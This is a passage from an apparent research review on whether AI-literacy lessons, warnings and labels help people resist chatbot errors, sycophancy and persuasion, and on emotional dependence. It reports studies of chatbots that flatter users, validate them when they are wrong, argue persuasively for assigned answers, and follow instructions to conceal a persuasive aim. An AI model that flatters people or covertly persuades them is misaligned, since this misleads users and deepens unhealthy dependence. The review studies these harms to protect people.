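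Lessons might teach people which questions a particular model tends to get wrong, rather than warn them about chatbots in general. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used software to search for patterns in GPT-3.5's mistakes on exam questions and taught users those patterns, but the users' answers with the model's help got no more accurate. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why this approach had failed.

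Stringham and colleagues judge whether a pattern is worth teaching by two measures:

coverage = the model's errors of this kind ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers of this kind ÷ right answers of this kind

If the chatbot that gets 10 of 100 answers wrong makes four of those errors in its 12 answers about local rules, the pattern's coverage is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Its error ratio is four wrong answers to eight right ones, or 0.5. A user who looks up only those 12 answers will catch four errors, while looking up 12 at random would catch about one.

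Some error patterns are worth teaching, but better models seem to have fewer of them. The researchers looked for kinds of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5 had five such kinds, which covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%, so someone who learned it perfectly would still be unprepared for the rest. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have even fewer patterns to teach.

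The patterns taught in 2023 may also have been poor. When Stringham and colleagues tested the earlier search method against patterns they already knew, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched those patterns. Asking GPT-4o what the failed questions had in common scored close to 4 in the best cases.

They also object that the final score would not show everything a user had learned. A user may rightly doubt the model and still not know the answer, like the Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's mistakes and then made their own. So the researchers asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the 2023 patterns, and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 of a standard deviation).

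However, people became much worse at predicting failures on some topics, which the averages don't show. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied the patterns to questions where the patterns didn't fit. Teaching people about specific weaknesses can therefore cause new mistakes if the descriptions are vague.

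This evidence is weak because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, everyone saw the same questions twice, and there was no control group. Participants also had to decide only whether to use the AI, and never had to reject a fluent wrong answer. The trial by Ayre and colleagues has the same limitation.

### Practising with a chatbot

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a workshop at a French school that included more practice. The study covered 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended the two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and why they make mistakes. Pupils then worked in small groups, predicting whether a given prompt would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the answer, and improving the prompt or asking a further question.

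Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem they received a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
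| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer poor prompts, with no significant difference for good ones. The pupils may have become better at telling good prompts from poor ones, or just more willing to write their own. Direct measures of how well they told the two apart are less clear. Average d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .15).

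If so, they had learned to do it well. Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored about 4 points lower on a problem when they replaced a good prompt than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. They also asked twice as many follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt, and these questions were associated with better final answers. The Estonian students learned to doubt ChatGPT but had little else to rely on, whereas the French pupils had practised what to do next.

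The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The study measured how pupils handled poor prompts, which differs from whether they accept false statements. The researchers note that they did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources or to detect sycophancy.

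In a smaller experiment, training improved the advice itself. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI. People did this before and after a lesson on writing prompts. Afterwards, the AI copied their wrong rankings less often. Mistakes from the conversation still appeared in its advice, however, and the researchers conclude that training users may not be enough.

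Self-ratings were again a poor guide in the French study, where pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores (0.01). *Train Yourself as an LLM* had people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. The French result is a reason for caution about this difference, since it also relies on self-ratings.

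### Learning from being wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people can learn which answers to trust without a lesson, just by using a chatbot and seeing how often it is right. Participants answered difficult questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. In experiment 1, with 123 students, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue as persuasively as it could for the answer they assigned. For each student, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. All the students had read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

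The students learned the right answer after each conversation, and the always-wrong adviser then became less persuasive. When it disagreed with students, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The always-right adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95%.

Experiment 2 was the same except that participants never learned the right answers. An adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Evidently, the caution at the start did not make up for the lack of feedback. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the right answer late or never. Marta, for example, may not learn that her deadline was invented until her landlord replies.

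Even with feedback, the students learned more about how reliable the adviser was than about how to judge its individual answers. In the fifth conversation, which covered a question they were unsure about, the researchers assigned the adviser a right or wrong position regardless of its record. Across all three groups, it persuaded students of false answers 82% of the time and of true ones 76% of the time, not a significant difference. An adviser that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded them of a false answer 96% of the time. One that had been wrong in all four still persuaded them in 61% of its fifth conversations.

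For everyday chatbots, this is a reason to choose a lesson's examples carefully. People who use a chatbot that is right 90% of the time will mostly learn to trust it, and a course full of its errors will teach them to distrust it, but neither will show them how to recognise the next error. Feedback probably needs to explain what distinguished the wrong answer from the right one. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations that contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception improved the decisions people later made without the AI. The paper's own theory is that people learn to judge claims mainly by making their own checks.

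It is uncertain how long the effects of these lessons last. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing people, while Puppart and Aru tested students straight after the lesson. According to *Verification Learning Theory*, the benefits of training people to resist misinformation faded within weeks or months where researchers measured them. But lessons on how to judge claims about medical treatments, taught in schools or through a podcast, still helped people a year later.

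Chatbot records could help to answer this question for AI. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 87 educators in higher education, who then built 214 chatbots. The team analysed more than 17,000 messages to those chatbots over a year and a half. Researchers could use similar records to compare trained and untrained people months after a course, without reminding anyone of what it taught.

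### Why some lessons only raise suspicion

A general warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they are able to spot errors but aren't looking for them. That was the case with the tissue samples, where anyone who compared the colours could see that the AI was wrong. With the maths puzzles, doubting ChatGPT's answer did not make the right answer any easier to see, so people would tend to doubt right and wrong answers alike. Other differences between the experiments could also explain their results. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same warning to people doing easy and hard versions of one task.

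When people can't judge an answer themselves, the lesson has to give them a way to do so. It might describe where the model fails, if the description is precise enough that people won't misapply it. It might also teach a habit, such as asking a follow-up question or opening a reliable source. People need to practise the habit on answers that include a realistic share of right ones, or they will learn to reject everything.

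A more useful course for Marta would have told her to look up every legal deadline. It would then have had her write several letters with a chatbot that gave true deadlines for some and false ones for others, and shown her afterwards which deadlines she had not checked.

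## Does knowing about flattery weaken its influence?

Marta can look up a legal deadline, but she can't look up whether she was fair to her sister. If she knows that chatbots flatter, the most she can do is give the chatbot's verdict less weight. People warned about flattery thought less of the chatbot, but researchers have not detected that it influenced them any less. Warnings about chatbots instructed to persuade have worked better, which may help explain why people might recognise flattery and still be influenced by it.

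### Labels on a flattering chatbot

In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used the same live-chat design as Cheng and colleagues, with eight turns about a real conflict. All 2,610 participants talked to the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, another saw a label disclosing that the chatbot was an AI, and the rest saw one of two sycophancy labels, which warned that the chatbot "may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong".

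The AI label had no detectable effect. The sycophancy labels lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, their belief that it was objective and their willingness to use it again. But these labels did not reliably weaken participants' belief that they had been in the right, or make them more willing to repair the relationship.

Even the effects on people's opinion of the chatbot were small, at about 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who saw a sycophancy label would have a lower opinion of the chatbot than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

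The researchers found no benefit from the sycophancy warning on influence, but the confidence intervals leave room for a small one. Before the experiment, they decided that an effect smaller than 0.15 of a standard deviation would be too small to matter. They could conclude that a label makes no practical difference only if the whole confidence interval lay within that bound. With four groups of about 650 people, the margin of error is roughly 0.11 either way, so an estimated benefit of 0.05 could reflect anything from a true benefit of 0.16 to a harm of 0.06.

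Any benefit would probably be small compared with the influence of the flattery itself. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people felt surer of themselves after flattery than after criticism, by about one point on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation of such ratings is 1.5 points, a label with an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would remove about 0.2 points, or a fifth of that gap.

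Because everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, the experiment can't show how much the flattery influenced people, or whether the labels helped them tell flattery from fair agreement. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the label gave them just as much reason to doubt a chatbot that told them so. To test whether the labels helped people tell the difference, researchers would also have to put them on an even-handed chatbot. If people then trusted both chatbots less, the labels would only have made them more suspicious.

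### A written warning and a video

Ye, Kraut and Rathje got much the same result with other kinds of warning. They used a written warning about sycophancy in an experiment with 940 people, and a video of the AI validating other people in an experiment with 650, so that viewers could see the fault for themselves. These interventions made the AI less appealing but not detectably less persuasive.

In the pooled analysis of 3,982 people, the interventions lowered the AI's perceived objectivity by 0.23 of a standard deviation but reduced attitude change by only 0.04. If about half of those people received an intervention, the margin of error on the attitude change figure would be at least 0.06, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 0.10 to an increase of 0.02. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but the label experiment's results allow for a larger one.

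One possible reason is the sycophancy blindness that the same team found. A general warning gives people a reason to look for flattery, but they can't discount flattery they don't recognise. They may rate the chatbot as less objective and still take each reply at face value.

### Warnings about persuasion

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people who talk to a chatbot know it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice in the week before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and the rest saw the same label plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and its actual instructions, which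 included hiding that aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. There is strong evidence that the AI label had little or no effect. The interval for its effect ran from −2.0 to 2.1 points, well within the bound of 3.7 points (0.15 of a standard deviation) that the researchers had set beforehand. At least 98% of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label told them almost nothing new. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

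People used the new information in the fuller disclosure. They were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, silently argued back more, and found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they were not significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think recognising the attempt helped people resist it, but they measured these reactions after the change in attitudes, so they can't show which caused which. They also can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it had instructions to hide that aim.

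A more general warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants stated their views on a political topic, talked to a chatbot instructed to change those views, and then stated them again. Some first read a short warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

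In the pooled results, the warning cut the change in views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. The sycophancy labels, by contrast, lowered trust without detectably reducing influence. However, Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured trust in the chatbot that people had just used, and a person can distrust one chatbot without thinking less of AI in general.

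The 48% figure may also be too high. The average reduction was 2.1 points out of 100, about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two calculations weight the results differently, and percentages are unstable in small groups. The second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning.

Two points out of 100 is also a small effect. On a scale like the one in the UK experiment, it would be about 0.08 standard deviations, which Ibrahim and colleagues could easily have missed. "Cut by half" and "no detectable effect" may therefore differ partly because they use different units. But Ibrahim and colleagues would probably have detected an effect as large as the fuller disclosure had in the UK, which was 0.25 standard deviations.

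*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a more elaborate aid, an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who saw these disclosures changed their beliefs significantly less than a control group. They also rated the chatbot 0.85 standard deviations lower for ethics and 0.78 lower for reliability. Their ratings of its capability were only 0.52 lower, so they seem to have objected more to how the chatbot used its abilities than to the abilities themselves.

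| Experiment | What people learned | Opinion of AI | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may flatter | 0.11 to 0.18 SD lower | No reliable change |
| Ye, Kraut and Rathje, pooled | The chatbot flatters | Objectivity 0.23 SD lower | 0.04 SD lower |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | Practically unchanged | Practically unchanged |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its persuasive aim and instructions | 5 points colder out of 100 | About half |
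| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade | No significant change in general trust | 48% lower |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Its manipulative tactics | 0.52 to 0.85 SD lower | Significantly lower |

(SD stands for standard deviation.)

None of the persuasion experiments shows that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The chatbots were always instructed to persuade, so a participant who ignored everything they wrote would have appeared fully protected. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to test how such warnings affect persuasion that benefits people. The loss could be considerable, since people who ignored the sycophantic but useful chatbot tested by Conlon and Schwardmann because of a warning would have missed the gain in accuracy.

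### Why persuasion may be easier to resist

In the American experiments, the chatbot argued against the participant's own view, unless that view was near the middle of the scale, so people could resist by keeping the opinion they had. Resisting flattery takes more effort, because people have to become less sure of something they already believe and would like to be true. They may welcome a warning when it helps them defend their opinions, but not when it gives them a reason to doubt themselves.

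The UK experiment is weak evidence against this explanation. Its chatbot argued for the policy whether or not the participant already supported it, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of the fuller disclosure depended on initial support. But they seem to have tested this for anger and arguing back, not for the change in attitudes. Researchers could test the explanation better by giving everyone the same warning and randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for or against what each person believes.

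People may also react more strongly to a chatbot's influence when they see a motive behind it than when they see a technical fault. Psychologists who study persuasion have long argued that people resist when they recognise that somebody is trying to change their mind. A campaign that tells its chatbot to hide its purpose is clearly trying to do this, whereas the sycophancy labels described a tendency of the software and gave people nobody to resent. Researchers could test this by comparing a label that describes sycophancy as a technical fault with one that explains how a company gains when users enjoy the chatbot and come back.

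Flattery may still influence people even when its motive is obvious. In Chan and Sengupta's study, a department store's praise influenced readers who saw through it, and its effect was stronger after a few days. Researchers should therefore measure a label's effect again some days after the conversation.

### Why people may trust a chatbot less and still follow it

The simplest explanation is that the warnings were too weak. Suppose a fall of one standard deviation in trust reduces flattery's influence by 0.3. The sycophancy labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot by at most 0.18, which would reduce its influence by only about 0.05. Even the pooled analysis by Ye, Kraut and Rathje would imply a reduction of only 0.07, which is hard to detect. The DISARM interface lowered reliability ratings much more, which would imply a reduction of 0.23.

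If this explanation is right, a stronger warning should work. Researchers could test this by varying the warning from a line of small print to a detailed demonstration, then checking whether influence falls as trust falls. However, the American experiments are some evidence against the explanation, because a short warning reduced persuasion without changing general trust much.

People may also respond to feeling understood. Marta may accept that the chatbot is a poor judge and still come away calmer and surer of her own version of events. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people chose a sycophantic AI mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. If so, a warning about the quality of the advice would not address much of the AI's appeal.

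However, feeling understood may do more to explain why people like the chatbot than why they change their minds, since one-sided facts changed attitudes in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. This may not hold for family quarrels. To find out, researchers could compare a chatbot that shows sympathy without judging who was right with one that coolly tells the user "you were right", and add a warning to half of the conversations with each. If feeling understood is what matters, sympathy alone should make people surer of themselves, and the warning should do little to prevent it.

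People may also accept that a chatbot flatters but think it mainly flatters others. Suppose Marta is 60% sure her sister was to blame, and an honest adviser would be right 80% of the time. If she didn't know about chatbot flattery, the chatbot's agreement would raise her confidence to 86%. If she thought it flattered her 80% of the time and was otherwise honest, its agreement would raise her confidence only to 63%. But she may think it flatters other people 80% of the time and her only 20% of the time, because she is fair-minded. Its agreement would then raise her confidence to 78%, and she would lose about two-thirds of the benefit of knowing about flattery.

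The video used by Ye, Kraut and Rathje might not correct this mistake, because a viewer can watch the AI validate other people and still think "they needed to hear that, but I really was right". A better test would give the chatbot the other person's likely account of a participant's own quarrel, then show the participant its reply. Marta would find it much harder to think of herself as an exception after seeing the chatbot take her sister's side. Researchers could also ask people to estimate how much the chatbot would influence them and an average user. If this explanation is right, the people with the largest gap between the two estimates should benefit least from a general warning.

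Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings may give people a false sense of protection. Someone who has read a label may feel alert to flattery and conclude that whatever still seems convincing must be true. The label would then make people trust some replies less and others more, and the two effects could cancel out. But a lack of change in influence doesn't show that this happened, because the result would be the same if people had ignored the label.

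To test for false confidence, researchers could ask people after the warning how well they expect to resist flattery, and compare their answers with how far their views then move. They could also tell some people that earlier readers of the warning were no harder to influence. If false confidence is the problem, knowing this should make them harder to influence. In the political experiments, warnings reduced influence overall, so any false confidence there was too weak to cancel the benefit.

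For personal conflicts, the most promising explanation seems to be that the chatbot leaves out the other person's side. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely than the others to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A label may lead Marta to discount the statement that she was right, but it doesn't remind her that her sister had just come off a night shift. She may spend eight turns thinking about her own hurt feelings and then judge the quarrel with those feelings freshest in her mind.

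This explanation suggests a remedy that requires no knowledge of flattery. After the conversation, the chatbot could ask Marta to write three sentences from her sister's point of view. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive the label, this exercise, both or neither. If the exercise makes people more willing to repair the relationship and the label adds nothing, the missing perspective probably explains more of their reluctance than misplaced trust does. If the label helps only when people also do the exercise, they may need both a reason to doubt the chatbot's account and an alternative to it.

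Several of these explanations could be true at once, and none implies that a perfect warning would remove all of flattery's influence. Even the simulated informed user in Chandra and colleagues' work sometimes came to believe something false.

### Changing what people type

Knowing about flattery might also help people get less flattering replies. Koyuturk and colleagues tested this in their survival-ranking experiment. The 60 participants, who had little experience of chatbots, completed two scenarios before training and two afterwards. In each, they ranked items alone and then with GPT-4o.

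Participants' mistakes carried over into the AI's advice. On average, 2.2 of a participant's first six choices were not in the experts' top six. Each extra wrong item predicted another 0.26 wrong items in the AI's advice. The researchers scored rankings from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the experts', with more weight on the top places. When the AI repeated all of a participant's wrong items instead of none, its advice scored about 0.39 lower. The participant's final ranking scored only about 0.09 lower, so people evidently did not adopt everything the AI suggested.

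Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that covered sycophancy. Then 28 people learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for agreement from the AI and for their own bias. They also learned five rules for prompts that reduce sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism and supporting evidence.

After the sycophancy training, the AI was much less likely to rank a participant's wrong items where the participant had. The odds fell by 74% relative to the change in the other group (plausible range 27% to 91%). But the AI was no less likely to include those items somewhere in its advice (p = .71). For instance, if someone had wrongly ranked a box of matches second, the AI might now rank it fifth, when it should have left it out. The participants' final rankings did not detectably improve either.

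Koyuturk and colleagues describe the reduced copying as an improvement in the AI's advice. That seems fair in a narrow sense, but they report no test of whether the advice moved closer to the experts' rankings after the training. By one measure, the sycophancy group's rankings also matched more closely at the start, so some of the later fall in matching may have been a return to a more typical level. Because both groups watched the video about sycophancy, the experiment compares two kinds of prompting advice and can't show whether knowing about sycophancy helps.

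The remaining errors may have little to do with flattery. The researchers point out that a language model is more likely to use words that already appear in the conversation. It may therefore repeat a wrong item simply because the user mentioned it, and asking for criticism would not remove that item from the conversation. Marta could avoid the problem by asking for the chatbot's ranking before giving her own. This is harder when she asks about the quarrel with her sister, because she has to describe it.

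### Coming back less often

The sycophancy labels made people less willing to use the chatbot again. This matters for dependence even if each conversation influences them as much as before. If a label leads Marta to call a friend on Thursday instead of returning to the chatbot, it has helped her. Fewer conversations could also reduce the chatbot's total influence. If each one made her slightly surer that her sister was to blame, six would probably do less damage than ten.

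Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more inclined to return to a chatbot, so a label that reduces this inclination addresses part of the problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* strengthens the case for such a label, because people who find talking to each other harder than talking to a chatbot have a growing reason to choose the chatbot.

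But the labels had only a small effect on people's willingness to return, and people were reporting their intentions after a single conversation. Someone who says they would rather not return may still go back when they are lonely or upset, or may switch to a chatbot without a label. The political experiments can't resolve this, because participants had to complete a minimum number of exchanges, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their design could not show whether a disclosure puts people off talking to a chatbot at all. To find out whether labels reduce dependence, researchers would have to show them to regular users for several weeks and record how often those users came back, how long they stayed and whether they spent more time with other people.

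## Does insight loosen emotional dependence and delusional belief?

The experiments on flattery measured people's views within minutes of a conversation, but dependence can build up over months and a delusion can take over someone's life within weeks. No published trial seems to have tested whether teaching people about chatbots reduces long-term dependence or helps anyone recover from a delusion. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of how dependence develops, surveys of AI literacy, a few well-documented cases and trials of patient education in psychiatry.

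Severe dependence appears to be rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users.

### What dependence scales count

Most researchers measure dependence with questionnaires, many adapted from scales for gaming, smartphone or social media addiction. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) compare several of them in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*.

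| Scale | Items | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Signs of addiction, such as preoccupation, loss of control and withdrawal |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI Scale | 6 | Similar signs, adapted from a social media scale |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Use for information and tasks that starts to interfere with daily life |
| LLMs Dependence Scale | 18 | "Existential" and "functional" dependence, including loss of independent problem-solving |
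| LLM-D12 | 12 | Reliance for tasks and decisions, and reliance for company, scored separately |

Tran and colleagues point out that a single addiction score may be much the same for someone who uses a chatbot intensively to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. The LLM-D12 questionnaire separates these two kinds of use. One item is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and another is about treating the chatbot as "a genuine companion". Its developers don't assume that a high score means harm.

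Researchers also disagree about whether chatbot addiction exists. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that the term has no agreed definition and that critics see too little evidence that it damages people's lives. Even people who consider themselves dependent may have few signs of withdrawal. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults who called themselves dependent gave a median rating of 2 out of 4 for feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without a chatbot, compared with 1 for the others.

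None of the scales, as Tran and colleagues describe them, tests whether people know that chatbots make errors or flatter. Researchers therefore have to measure insight separately to relate it to dependence, and they have mostly used self-ratings.

People's reasons for using a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed up 114 people and found that stronger motives for using AI, including practical ones, predicted more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did. But emotional use and problematic use were measured in the same survey, so the study can't show which came first. The problematic-use scale also counts turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem, so the two measures partly overlap.

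### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a randomised study of chatbot use (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

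The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. For emotional dependence, they adapted questions about craving another person, so a high score meant needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it.

On average, participants were very slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they also had slightly less contact with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether chatbots caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

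Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended up more dependent, by about 0.10 points for each standard deviation of extra daily use. They were also slightly lonelier and saw less of other people. The researchers adjusted for starting scores, but participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, a breakup in the second week might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

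The random assignment gives better evidence about the type of chatbot, though the differences were small. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than people using text. Discussing personal topics lowered dependence scores by 0.06 points compared with choosing topics freely, but left people slightly lonelier. The benefits of voice faded with heavy use. People talked for longer with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day, versus 4.4 with text), so comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the voice's effect.

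The study provides little evidence on whether people's beliefs about AI protect them. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, but they rated their trust only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence, or people may have come to trust something they already relied on. Of the beliefs people held at the start, a positive attitude to AI was associated with less loneliness at the end. These analyses were exploratory, and none covered knowledge of chatbot errors or flattery.

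Fang and colleagues argue that AI literacy courses focus too much on technical ideas and should also cover the psychological effects of using chatbots. This seems sensible, since someone can understand how a language model predicts words and still turn to it every night instead of calling a friend. But their study didn't test such a course.

### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five experiments with 3,075 people that varied chatbot flattery. In the longest, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

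By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than among people who used the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

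But they didn't spend detectably less time with other people, so the experiment doesn't show dependence in the sense used here. A change in where people would turn for advice could be a step towards dependence, but three weeks is too short to tell.

The shorter experiments suggest how a flattering chatbot might compete with friends in providing emotional support. People said they wanted this support much more from those close to them than from an AI, but the sycophantic chatbot gave them more of it than the neutral one did. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Marta might therefore see less reason to call anyone about her sister.

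In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This supports the suspicion that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from criticism rather than flattery.

None of the experiments taught people about flattery. In the three-week experiment, people who had trusted AI advice less beforehand were not detectably less affected. If general distrust protected people strongly, we would expect some sign of it there. But the overall effects were so small that the experiment could easily have missed differences between groups. People can also distrust AI without knowing that it flatters.

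In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The researchers call for tests of warnings but expect preventing these effects to depend mainly on changing the models.

### Do people who know more depend less?

Survey results are mixed. In *Addicted to AI?*, a study of trainee teachers, self-rated AI literacy had no overall relation to dependence, but trainees who rated their literacy higher were less dependent after adjusting for trust in AI and social norms.

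This can happen when literacy goes together with something that increases dependence. Suppose one extra point of literacy lowers dependence by 0.2 points directly, but also raises trust by 0.5 points, and each point of trust raises dependence by 0.4. Then

total change in dependence = −0.2 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0

If these invented figures described cause and effect, a course that raised knowledge without raising trust would reduce dependence by 0.2 points, while a course that raised both would not reduce it.

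*AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* found that more dependent students had stronger motives to use AI for escape, company and entertainment. These links were weaker among students who rated their own AI literacy higher, but such self-ratings have almost no relation to scores on knowledge tests. In the study of trainee teachers, most rated themselves near the top of the scale.

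Even with a good test of AI literacy, a survey couldn't show whether literacy prevents dependence. Heavy users may learn more about AI from hours of use and from reading forums, which could hide a real benefit of knowledge. Or people who find a chatbot comforting may avoid learning why it is so agreeable, so ignorance would look like a cause of dependence when it was partly a result. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the general point that a survey taken at one time can't establish which of two things came first. Repeated surveys would help establish the order, but loneliness or lack of education could still affect both knowledge and dependence.

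People can also recognise flattery and become attached to it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analysed Reddit discussions and found that about 1.4% of the material concerned addiction. Some users said they had become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT's validation, and some compared this to an addiction. Others may see no reason to resist. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study who described a sycophantic chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Teaching such people to spot flattery would point out something they already recognise and like.

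### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot "is unable to feel human emotion". Higley (2026) explains in *Ask the expert* that lawmakers expect such reminders to make people less dependent. Another reason for reminders is that a child or a confused adult may believe that a person is replying. A notice also interrupts a long conversation, which gives the user a chance to stop.

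Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who research health and technology, argued in February 2026 that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or harmful. Their opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, cites studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached even though they knew their companions weren't human. Some people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and think it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminders could make these users more attached.

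Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry about reminding people who feel they have nobody else that their chatbot isn't human. The reminder may make these people lonelier, they warn, and in the most extreme cases could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They don't oppose all reminders, and accept that these may do less harm in less emotional conversations.

Their strongest point is that most users learn nothing new from reminders. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

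But studies of people who are already attached can't show that knowledge fails to prevent attachment. Suppose 1,000 people know that a chatbot isn't human and 20 of them become attached, while 100 people don't know and 10 of them become attached. A researcher who interviewed only the 30 attached people would find that two-thirds of them knew, but not that people who knew were one-fifth as likely to become attached.

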